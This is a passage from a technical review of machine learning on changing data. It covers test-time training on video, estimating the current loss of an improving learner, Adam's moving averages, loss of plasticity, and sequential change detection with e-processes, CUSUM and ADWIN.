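Tracking has a stronger case when the world has too many parts for the learner to hold in memory at once. A learner that meets those parts one after another can use its memory for the current part and overwrite it when it moves on. Kumar and colleagues argue that it may then reach an accuracy that would otherwise need far more capacity than it has. This depends on temporal coherence, because the learner has to stay in one part long enough to benefit from what it learns there.

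*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats explicit limits on memory as somewhat arbitrary, partly because computers get larger and a limit that binds today may not bind later. The paper instead models the agent as a program running inside its own environment, so the agent is always smaller than the environment. The agent is rewarded for behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn, and its success is measured against a copy that has stopped learning. In the experiments, standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep this up, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. The test shows how hard continual adaptation is for current networks, but not how often adaptation is needed, because the reward is defined so that any agent that stops learning falls short.

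*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival hypothesis from Huh and colleagues (2024), that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If Huh and colleagues are right, a large enough model might represent most of the hidden states that matter, and tracking would become less necessary.

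### Tests on video

Video suits a test of this argument because neighbouring frames are very alike and distant ones are not, even when the surroundings hardly change, as when someone films while walking out of a lecture hall into the street. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with a network that had learned to outline objects in still images. They kept training it during each video, without labels, by hiding 80% of a frame and having the network reconstruct the hidden part. One version trained on the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds, and carried its parameters forward from frame to frame. Another trained on all frames of the video in random order, including those still to come, and Wang and colleagues used its test score to choose when to stop training.

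In *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026) ran a newer method on the same videos. Their network predicts the next frame and trains only when that frame's surprise, a measure of how much new information it contains, is more than one standard deviation above the recent average. It also undoes the effect of each frame that leaves the window.

| Training during the video | Outlining individual objects (average precision) | Labelling street scenes (% overlap) |
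|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 53.8 |
| Current frame only, then reset | 35.4 | 53.6 |
| All frames, shuffled | 33.6 | 53.2 |
| Last 1.6 seconds | 37.6 | 55.4 |
| Modi and colleagues | 45.1 | 57.3 |

Training on recent frames worked better than training on the whole video on both tasks, despite the advantages given to the all-frames version. An earlier study, *Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference* (2018), found the same on a 20-minute driving video. A small network that adapted during the video consistently outperformed one trained beforehand on every fifth frame of that video.

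Wang and colleagues also ran the shuffling test, putting the frames of the street videos in random order. The version with the 1.6-second window then did worse than the network with no extra training. The frames were the same, so its gain on the original videos must have come from the order of the frames.

In the first task, most of the improvement over the fixed network comes from training on the current frame alone, and the short memory adds 2.2 points to that. The scores for that task come from only three videos of about five minutes each. Modi and colleagues changed the training task as well as the treatment of old frames, so we can't attribute all of their higher scores to forgetting. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model prepared for every possible future has less capacity for the one that arrives. This is the limited-memory argument again. But they trained only one size of network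 this way, with about 69 million parameters, and a much larger one might do as well without adapting.

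## Why does the target move when the data are i.i.d.?

Suppose a learner predicts each flip of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, with the average of all earlier flips, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result. After one flip its prediction is 0 or 1, so its loss on the second flip is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On flip t its expected loss is the variance of the flip plus the variance of the average, or 0.25 + 0.25/(t − 1). This is 0.5 on the second flip, 0.275 on the 11th and 0.2525 on the 101st. The flips are i.i.d., but the losses do not all have the same distribution because the learner's prediction changes as it sees more flips.

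These are *prequential losses*, meaning that the learner incurs each one on a new observation before training on it. Each loss is a fair test because the model has never seen the observation, but the model changes from one loss to the next. The average therefore covers all the models the learner has had, most of which it has since replaced. If the learner is improving, its recent mean loss will tend to be lower than its all-time mean loss, even though the source has not changed.

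### How far an average loss lags behind

The *excess loss* is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable one. Suppose it is c/√t at step t, a common rate in online learning. To find the all-time mean at step t, replace the sum over earlier steps s with an integral:

(1/t)(c/√1 + c/√2 + … + c/√t) ≈ (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ c/√s ds = (1/t) × 2c√t = 2c/√t.

The latest half of the run has t/2 losses, so its mean is

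(2/t) ∫ c/√s ds from t/2 to t = (2/t) × 2c(√t − √(t/2)) = 4c(1 − 1/√2)/√t ≈ 1.17c/√t.

With c = 1, the true excess loss after 10,000 steps is 0.01. The mean excess loss is 0.0199 over all steps, 0.0117 over the latest half and 0.01003 over the last 100 steps. More data will shrink all these numbers, but the all-time mean will stay at about twice the current excess loss. The ratio is larger for learners that improve faster. The coin learner's excess loss falls as 1/t, so after 10,000 flips its all-time mean is nearly ten times the current value.

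The mean of the latest half lags less but uses only half as many losses, so its variance is twice as large. Let b be the standard deviation of a single loss. The expected squared error is then about (c² + b²)/t for the all-time mean and (0.03c² + 2b²)/t for the latest half. The latest half is more accurate if c is larger than b, but if the losses are noisy enough that b is larger, the all-time mean is more accurate despite its lag.

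### Scoring two models on the same observation

A window reduces the lag by throwing away old losses. Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh (2025), in *OEUVRE*, keep the old losses and correct them for the changes in the model since. Their estimator scores each new observation zₜ on both the current model and the previous one. Write ℓₜ(zₜ) and ℓₜ₋₁(zₜ) for the two losses. The estimate Lₜ of the current model's expected loss starts at the first loss and then follows

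Lₜ = ℓₜ(zₜ) + (1 − aₜ)(Lₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ₋₁(zₜ)),

where the weight aₜ lies between 0 and 1. The same rule in another order is

Lₜ = aₜℓₜ(zₜ) + (1 − aₜ)(Lₜ₋₁ + [ℓₜ(zₜ) − ℓₜ₋₁(zₜ)]).

Without the term in square brackets, this would be a discounted mean of the prequential losses with step size aₜ. The bracketed term estimates how much the last training step changed the expected loss, and adding it brings the old estimate up to date. A hard observation raises both losses in the brackets, so most of the noise it adds cancels in their difference.

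For example, suppose the old estimate is 0.30, and an unusually hard observation has a loss of 0.50 on the previous model and 0.48 on the current one. With a weight of 0.1, the discounted mean rises to 0.318, even though the only evidence about the model is that it has improved slightly. OEUVRE subtracts the 0.02 drop in loss from the old estimate before averaging, which gives 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.300.

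Both scores are fair tests because the learner trains on each observation only when the next one arrives. This requires one additional evaluation per step, and memory use stays constant.

The best weight depends on how much one observation can change the model. Let b now be an upper bound on the standard deviation of a loss, and dₜ an upper bound on the standard deviation of the bracket. Pardeshi and colleagues show that the variance of the estimation error is at most Vₜ, where V₁ = b² and

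Vₜ = (aₜb + (1 − aₜ)dₜ)² + (1 − aₜ)²Vₜ₋₁.

The first term is the noise that the new observation adds, and the second is what remains of the old error. Setting the derivative with respect to aₜ to zero gives the weight that minimises the bound,

aₜ = (Vₜ₋₁ − dₜ(b − dₜ)) / (Vₜ₋₁ + (b − dₜ)²).

If this is negative, the weight is 0 and the estimator only adds the correction. If dₜ is as large as b, the weight is 1 and the estimator restarts from the newest loss. Two other cases connect the rule to the averages in the coin example. If the model has stopped changing, dₜ is zero, the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the estimate is the all-time mean. If the model keeps changing by the same small amount d, the weight settles at d/b, a constant step size.

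The values of dₜ come from *uniform stability*, a bound on how much one more observation can change the model's loss on any example. For a learner that refits to all past data after each observation, the bound falls as 1/t under suitable conditions on the loss. For online gradient descent, which takes a small step against the slope of each new loss, the bound is proportional to the learning rate, which typically falls as 1/√t.

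If the data are i.i.d., the losses have bounded variance and dₜ goes to zero, then the expected squared error of the estimate goes to zero at least as fast as the larger of 1/t and dₜ. An earlier guarantee for the all-time mean of prequential losses required the models to converge to a fixed limit, but this one only requires successive models to become more alike. The guaranteed rate can be slow. If dₜ falls as 1/√t, the guarantee allows a typical error that falls as t^(−1/4), while the all-time mean in the c/√t example has an error of order 1/√t. The theory also requires weights fixed in advance, which excludes training methods that adapt their step sizes to the data.

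Pardeshi and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 1,000 observations and discounted means with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, and compared OEUVRE with whichever setting came closest to the true loss. This gave the competing estimators a large advantage, because nobody would know the true loss in practice. OEUVRE set its own constants from the first 30 observations. In runs of 10,000 i.i.d. observations, it roughly matched the best competitor at linear regression and at combining the advice of a few experts whose losses were always 0 or 1. It did better when there were many such experts, or when the experts' losses could take any value between 0 and 1.

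They also ran it on four real datasets that drift, a case the guarantee does not cover. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate, using the model's average loss on the next 50 observations as the true value.

| Dataset | All-time mean | Best window | Best discounted mean | OEUVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.0054 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| Bikes | 0.0293 | 0.0142 | 0.0138 | 0.0158 |
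| Chick weights | 0.0520 | 0.0155 | 0.0151 | 0.0171 |
| Wine quality | 0.0230 | 0.0151 | 0.0163 | 0.0193 |

OEUVRE's error is 6% to 28% above that of the best tuned competitor. It comes closest on the bike-sharing data, where the drift is gradual and seasonal. The bracket corrects only for changes in the model, so when the source changes, old losses remain in the estimate until their weight decays.

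### Movement inside a network

In a neural network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so most layers receive inputs that shift throughout training. *Batch normalisation*, a common technique, rescales each unit's activity using its mean and variance over the current batch, a small group of training examples. After training, the network may receive only one example at a time, so a discounted mean of these statistics is kept during training for use afterwards. Its step size is often 0.1, which gives an effective memory of 19 batches.

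Suppose that, on fixed data, a unit's mean activity rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 updates. The all-time mean ends near 0.5, although the finished network's true mean is 1. The discounted mean lags by 9 updates, the average age of its samples, and ends less than 0.001 below the true value. Statistics of the raw inputs can also shift if the learner influences what it observes. The agent in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) keeps running statistics of its observations and rewards, which both depend on its behavior.

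Gradients move for a similar reason. A *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter, and training moves the parameter against it. For a parameter w with loss (w − x)²/2, the gradient is w − x. If the observations x are i.i.d. with mean μ, the expected gradient is w − μ, which shrinks to zero as w approaches μ. An all-time mean of the gradients would still include the large early ones and could push w past μ.

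A deep network can change more from one update to the next than even specialists expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of every action and choosing the highest. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10% of game states. The median guess was 1,000, and the measured answer was about one. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had stopped improving.

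To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then fixed the distribution of the data. The changes continued at a similar rate. They also continued when the agents learned from the rewards that had actually followed each action, which fixed the targets too. Replacing the deep network with a linear function greatly reduced the changes. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the combination of deep learning and noisy updates. Updating the network on a few examples also changes its outputs for many other states.

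### Targets built from predictions

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. Waiting for all those rewards would take too long, so many methods set the target to the next reward plus the discounted value that the learner currently predicts for the next state.

In a world with a single state, a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If V is the current estimate, the target is 1 + 0.99V. The target is 1 when V is 0 and rises towards 100 as the estimate improves, though the world doesn't change and there is no noise. Each update with step size a multiplies the distance between V and 100 by 1 − 0.01a.

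With a constant step size of 0.1, V reaches 99.3 after 5,000 updates. With step sizes of 1/n, V is the all-time mean of the targets and reaches only 13 after a million updates. Getting to 50 would take about 10³⁰ updates. The 1/n steps satisfy both of the Robbins–Monro conditions, so V does converge, but it does so slowly because the all-time mean includes every target that the learner computed when its predictions were far too low, and those targets make the later ones too low as well.

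Deep networks often need a slower target than this, because training them on their own latest predictions can make them unstable. The usual remedy is a *target network*, an older copy of the network that computes the targets. One agent that Schaul and colleagues studied replaced its copy every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates. The target network can also be a discounted mean of the learner's successive parameters. An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) uses a step size of 0.005 for this mean, which gives an effective memory of 399 updates. The discounted mean changes smoothly, while a periodic copy stays fixed for a long time and then changes the targets abruptly when it is replaced.

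### Adam's two averages

Such jumps matter because most deep networks learn with *Adam*, a training rule that itself relies on averages of past gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a discounted mean m of the gradients and a discounted mean v of their squares:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × gradient,
v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × gradient²,
step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual factors are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so the step sizes of the two means are 0.1 and 0.001, and their effective memories are 19 and 1,999 updates. Both means start at zero. To remove that starting value, Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t counts the updates since training began.

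If the gradient is constant, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the parameter moves by the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradients are pure noise around zero, m largely averages them out, and a typical step is only 0.23 of the learning rate. Dividing m by √v therefore makes steps larger when the gradients are more consistent.

It works less well when gradients suddenly change size. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, consider a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times as large. After j further updates, the new gradient has a weight of 1 − β₁ʲ in m, and its square has a weight of 1 − β₂ʲ in v. Leaving out ε, the step as a multiple of the learning rate is

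(β₁ʲ + k(1 − β₁ʲ)) / √(β₂ʲ + k²(1 − β₂ʲ)).

For very large k, the first step is 0.1/√0.001 = √10, about 3.2 times the learning rate. By the same formula, the steps grow until the twelfth update, when they reach 6.6 times the learning rate. By then, the numerator reflects most of the change, but the denominator still reflects very little.

| Updates since the change | Tenfold rise | Tenfold rise, clock reset | Tenfold fall | Tenfold fall, clock reset |
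|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The steps in the table are calculated from the formula and are again given as multiples of the learning rate. After the gradient falls, the steps are too small for thousands of updates because v still contains the old squared gradients. A single outlier has a similar effect. One gradient 100 times the usual size raises v from 1 to about 11, which cuts the steps to roughly a third of their normal size once the outlier has faded from m. A thousand updates later, they are still less than half their normal size. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) analyses a simple case with rare large gradients and finds that the expected progress is at most proportional to the square root of 1 − β₂. Making the memory of v four times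 as long would halve that limit.

### Resetting the clock

The columns headed "clock reset" show the remedy that Ellis and colleagues proposed in 2024. Whenever the learner switches to a new target, their version of Adam keeps m and v but resets the count t to zero. The corrections for the starting value then apply again. Early on they enlarge v far more than m, so the steps shrink. If the gradient has become vastly larger, each step is exactly one learning rate. If the gradient has not changed, the reset temporarily cuts the learning rate, to 0.32 of its usual value on the first update and 0.15 on the twelfth. If the gradient has fallen, the steps were already too small, and the reset shrinks them further.

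On ten Atari games with periodically copied target networks, resetting only Adam's clock brought agents to 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam. Setting m and v to zero as well gave 23.5%, so the old averages were evidently still useful. With another learning method, resetting the clock did better than ordinary Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games.

It is less clear that the benefit came from preventing oversized steps. Ellis and colleagues measured gradients under ordinary Adam in a different game and found that they grew by only about 29% after each change of target. By the formula, a lasting rise of that size makes steps at most 27% too large. Ellis and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from the temporary cut in the learning rate, since gradual cuts also help on fixed problems.

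*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) applies the same idea to individual weights. Its method removes some weights during training and later regrows others with m and v at zero. Each regrown weight gets its own step count, because with the global count its first step would again be √10 times the learning rate.

### Equal memories

Another approach is to give m and v the same memory by setting β₁ = β₂. Both means then use the same weights, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so no sequence of gradients can push a step above the learning rate. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found in an extensive study of language-model training that equal values were often optimal or close to it.

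*Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mismatch between β₁ and β₂ matters even without sudden jumps. Suppose a gradient keeps its sign and grows by a small fraction δ per update. A discounted mean lags by the average age of its samples, which is 9 updates for m and 999 for v. To a first approximation, m is 1 − 9δ times the current gradient, and √v is 1 − 999δ times the gradient's size. The size of m/√v is therefore about 1 + 990δ, so growth of only 0.01% per update makes the steps about 10% too large.

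Fernández-Hernández and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Every update used the whole dataset, so the gradients contained no sampling noise and could change only because the network did. For parameters whose gradient had kept its sign for 1,000 updates, they split each step into a part that depends only on the sign, a part due to the mismatch in memory, and a remainder. With the usual factors, the mismatch made up 45% of the total and the sign 42%. With both factors at 0.9, the sign made up 98% and the mismatch contributed nothing. The network's own movement can therefore have a large effect, though they add that smoother steps do not always mean better predictions.

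Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reviews studies in which bringing the factors closer together prevented some collapses in performance. But Ellis and colleagues found that equal factors did no better than the usual ones on their Atari games. Researchers in the field also commonly raise ε from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which makes steps less sensitive to sudden large gradients after very small ones.

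If the factors are equal, one still has to choose how long their shared memory should be. In *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) recommend setting 1/(1 − β) to about a thousandth of the number of updates for which training remains useful. This gives β = 0.9 for 10,000 updates and 0.95 for 20,000. In 11 experiments with image and language models, they compared this rule with the best single β across all of them, 0.944. The rule's worst result was 0.89% above the lowest loss found in that experiment, compared with 1.33% for the single value. The average gap was about the same, 0.31% for the rule and 0.29% for the single value. The rule therefore helps more in the worst cases than in typical ones, and it requires an estimate of how long training will remain useful.

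*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on the distance between Adam's parameters and a moving optimum. The averaging in m reduces the noise to a level proportional to (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), which is again a/(2 − a) with a = 1 − β₁, but it adds an error from outdated gradients proportional to β₁². In simulations of four problems, plain gradient descent tracked the optimum better when the optimum moved fast and the noise was low, and Adam did better when the optimum moved slowly and the noise was high. The optimum moved at random in these simulations, but Adam's steps depend only on the gradients, not on why they change.

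*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) tests more directly which of Adam's averages carries the effect of past training, and finds that it is v, the one with the longer memory. The experiment took pairs of networks with a common ancestor but different later training, swapped either m or v between them, and continued training. Swapping m hardly changed how the networks adapted over the next ten updates. Swapping v reversed the difference in adaptation between them, in one comparison from +0.0324 to −0.0141, and resetting Adam nearly removed it.

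### When a network can no longer learn

A shorter memory helps when old data have too much weight, but some networks gradually lose the ability to learn from new data. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes it from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases old knowledge. A network that has lost plasticity may still perform well on what it learned before. Loss of plasticity is a particular problem for learners that generate their own targets, because they have to fit new ones throughout training.

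One mechanism can be seen in a *ReLU* unit, a common type of unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for each of its weights is proportional to how much a small change in that weight would affect the unit's output. Suppose an oversized step makes the unit's input negative for every example in the data. Its output is then always zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so every gradient is zero. The unit is "dead", and it stays dead unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive again.

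A larger step size or a shorter window can't revive a dead unit, because the correction is the step size times zero. Clearing Adam's averages doesn't help either. A shorter memory may still prevent some of the damage. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Clare Lyle and others that the share of dead units stopped growing with a smaller β₂. Repairing the network requires changing it directly, for example by resetting dead units or whole layers. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes each layer towards preserving the distances between its inputs, and shows how this can revive dead units.

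It is uncertain how often loss of plasticity occurs outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that earlier studies switched tasks abruptly, and finds that the loss is less of an issue when the change is gradual. If that also holds for self-generated targets, it would favour a target network that moves smoothly over one that jumps. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found severe loss in a language model, but that study used synthetic text and a model with fewer than a million parameters.

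One way to test a network's plasticity is to train a new network on the same recent data, with the same step size. If the new network fits the latest targets much better, the old one has probably lost plasticity, and changing how it weights past data will not be enough.

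## How can a real change be told from noise?

Sampling noise, correlation and changes in the learner can all move a recent average while the source stays the same, so a test for drift has to allow for them. To see the effect of noise alone, suppose the observations are i.i.d. with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of each new block of 100 then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it lands more than 0.196 from zero in 5% of blocks. A rule that treats each such block as a change raises a false alarm about once in 20 blocks, or once in 2,000 observations. Over 10,000 observations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

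Checking the last 100 observations after every new one, instead of checking separate blocks, brings the first false alarm after roughly 500 observations rather than 2,000. The window now also covers every position between the blocks, so a check can catch a stretch of high values that straddles two of them.

Using all the data at each check doesn't prevent false alarms either. If the observer checks after every observation whether the all-time mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the chance of at least one false alarm climbs slowly towards 100%.

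| Observations so far | Limit for a single check | Chance of a false alarm by now, checking every time | Limit that holds at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 19% | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 37% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 53% | 0.104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 65% | 0.036 |

An observer who can choose any stretch of the record, of any length, can find even stronger evidence of a change that never happened. *Limiting distribution for the maximal standardized increment of a random walk* (Kabluchko and Wang, 2012) studies the largest standardised mean over all such stretches. For Gaussian noise it grows like √(2 log n), where n is the number of observations. That is 4.3 standard errors for 10,000 observations and 6.4 for a billion. Any fixed cut-off therefore gives a false alarm eventually, but a higher one takes much longer to do so. By the Gaussian formula, raising the cut-off from 4 to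 5 standard errors makes the wait for the first false alarm about 70 times as long.

### Limits that hold at all times

The last column of the table comes from a method that measures evidence like a gambler's account. Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads and starts with 1 unit. Each head multiplies the account by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1, so the account's expected value is 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop.

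An *e-process* is any non-negative account of this kind whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, as long as nothing has changed. Suppose the gambler stops when the account first reaches 20. The expected value is then at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, and that expected value can't exceed 1, so the chance is at most 5%. *Ville's inequality* is the general form of this result. If nothing has changed, the probability that the account ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone looks at it.

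If the coin in fact lands heads 60% of the time, the logarithm of the account grows on average by

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201

per flip and reaches log 20 after about 149 flips. This growth rate is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new coin from the old one, a measure of how much evidence each observation supplies on average.

A gambler who doesn't know the size or direction of the bias can spread the money over many different bets. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use such a mixture for noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian. Write x̄ₙ for the mean of the first n observations, θ for the mean under test and ρ for a constant that sets the typical size of the bets. The account is

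Mₙ = exp(ρ²n²(x̄ₙ − θ)² / (2(1 + ρ²σ²n))) / √(1 + ρ²σ²n).

Setting Mₙ equal to 1/α and solving for the distance between x̄ₙ and θ gives a limit that holds at all times:

√(2(1 + ρ²σ²n) × log(√(1 + ρ²σ²n)/α)) / (ρn).

The table uses α = 0.05 and ρ² = 0.1. The limit rises from 3.0 standard errors at 100 observations to 3.6 at 10,000. In absolute terms the limit still shrinks to zero, so any lasting difference from θ eventually exceeds it.

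The all-time mean can take a long time to cross the limit if the change comes late. Suppose the true mean rises from 0 to 0.2 after 10,000 observations. The all-time mean must reach about 0.033 to cross the limit, which takes around 2,000 more observations because the old data dilute the new.

### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this dilution by discarding old evidence that nothing has changed. It needs the distribution p of the data before the change and the distribution q after it. The learner keeps one number, S, which starts at zero and follows

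Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log(q(xₙ)/p(xₙ))).

For Gaussian noise and a rise in the mean from 0 to d, the logarithm is d(xₙ − d/2)/σ². With σ = 1 and d = 0.2 it is 0.2xₙ − 0.02, so observations above 0.1 are evidence for the change and those below 0.1 are evidence against it. If the first four observations are 0.5, −1.2, 0.9 and 1.4, the values of S are 0.08, 0, 0.16 and 0.42. The second observation would have taken S to −0.18, but S is reset to zero whenever it would become negative. The learner raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

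To see what h controls, consider a second number that adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × q(xₙ)/p(xₙ), with R₀ = 0.

Before any change, the ratio q/p has an expected value of 1, so the expected value of R rises by 1 per observation. At the time T of the first alarm, the expected value of R therefore equals the expected value of T. When S is above zero, e^S is the largest term in R, so R is at least e^h when the alarm comes. The average time to a false alarm, or *average run length*, is therefore at least e^h. A threshold h of log 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 observations.

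After the change, S rises by d²/(2σ²) per observation on average. To reach log A, where A is the guaranteed average run length, it needs about

2σ² log A / d²

observations. For σ = 1, d = 0.2 and A = 10,000, this is 2 × 9.21/0.04, or 460.

### False alarms against delay

No method can do much better when false alarms must be very rare. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that, as the required average run length γ grows, any detector's worst average delay is at least about (log γ)/I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation.

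Their proof divides time into blocks of f observations. If the average run length is γ, some block must have at most an f/γ chance of a false alarm, given none before it. Suppose the change happens at the start of that block. It can raise the probability of an alarm by at most a factor of the likelihood ratio of the data, which over f observations is typically about e^(fI). So the chance of an alarm in the block is at most about e^(fI) × f/γ. This is negligible if f is clearly shorter than (log γ)/I, so the detector will probably miss the change for at least that long.

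For Gaussian noise, I = d²/(2σ²), which gives the same 460 observations. When a coin's chance of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean also shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. In that case I = 0.0201, and the formula gives 457 flips.

However, both the lower bound and the formula for CUSUM become accurate only for very long run lengths. In this example, a threshold of 9.21 is much stricter than necessary. When the alarm comes, the evidence for many neighbouring starting times is nearly as strong as for the best one, and R is far above e^h. By David Siegmund's standard approximation, false alarms would come only about once in 630,000 observations. A threshold of 5.1 is enough to limit them to one in 10,000, and cuts the average delay to about 217 observations.

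| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | Delay of CUSUM tuned to one false alarm per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 460 | 217 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.05 | 7,368 | 1,480 |

The last column, which also uses Siegmund's approximation, assumes that S is at zero when the change occurs. This is the worst case, which is what matters under the criterion Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) contrasts Lorden's criterion with a milder one by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the data before the change instead of assuming the least favourable data. Ram and Ramdas note that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's criterion if both distributions are known.

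Detecting smaller shifts lengthens the delay more than reducing false alarms does. For a shift of 0.2, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 115 observations to the delay, while halving the shift to 0.1 adds nearly 400.

### Which false-alarm rate?

A detector with an average run length of 10,000 can still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation with probability one half, and otherwise at the 19,999th, has this average but is useless. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies a class of detectors that can't behave like this. An *e-detector* is a non-negative quantity whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to then, as is true of R. If the alarm sounds when the e-detector reaches b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations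 is at most t/b. For b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 observations is at most 5%.

The review *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes two standards stricter than the average run length. One limits the chance of a false alarm before a chosen date, and the other limits it over the entire stream. Saha and Ramdas calculate how much the second lengthens the detection delay. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below α forever, their detector has to divide α among infinitely many possible starting times, with less for later ones. This adds roughly (log t)/I to the delay for a change at time t, or about 460 observations for a shift of 0.2 after 10,000 observations. In their setting, such a detector also has some chance of never detecting a real change, which makes its average delay infinite, so they bound the delay with high probability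 instead.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM with d = 0.2 and h = 5.1 performs worse if the true shift is different. If the mean rises by only 0.1, S has no upward trend and reaches the threshold through noise, after about 710 observations on average. If it rises by 0.05, detection takes about 2,100 observations on average, compared with 1,480 for a CUSUM built for that shift. If the mean falls, S stays near zero, so the learner needs a second CUSUM to detect falls.

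Often the learner doesn't know the original mean either. Saha and Ramdas therefore test each candidate value of θ as a mean that never changed. For each one, they start an account like M at every observation and add up the accounts. The detector raises an alarm only when the total is at least A for every θ, meaning that no constant mean fits the data. Its average run length is at least A. If the change comes late enough for the detector to have learned the original mean, the delay is again about 2σ² log A/d², so to a first approximation, not knowing either mean doesn't lengthen the delay. An early change is much harder to find, and one at the first observation is impossible to find, because the data then look like a stationary sequence with the new mean. The method is also slow, since it keeps an account for each past observation and the total work grows with the square of the length of the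 record.

If a detector starts a new test at every observation, its delay is easy to bound, as a proof in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows. One of the tests starts immediately after the change and uses only new data. The detector raises an alarm no later than that test does, so its delay is at most the time that test needs to reject the old distribution.

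### ADWIN

After an alarm, the learner must still decide which data to keep. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) combines this decision with detecting the change. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). It estimates the current mean by averaging over a window whose length depends on the data.

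After each observation, ADWIN adds the new value to the window and considers every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₁ observations and a newer part of n₂. If the means of the two parts differ by at least

√(log(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n₂))

for some split, it drops the older part and checks the remaining window again. Otherwise the window keeps growing. This is the version that Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse. The original threshold combines n₁ and n₂ slightly differently.

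The constant δ controls false cuts. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the mean of n independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) or more with probability at most 2δ. A run of T observations contains fewer than T² possible windows. With δ = 1/T³, the probability that at least one window's mean differs by this much is therefore at most 2/T. If none does, ADWIN never cuts a stationary record. Bifet and Gavaldà's proof treated the length of the current window as fixed, although it depends on the data. Komiyama and colleagues fix this by using a bound that holds for all possible windows at once.

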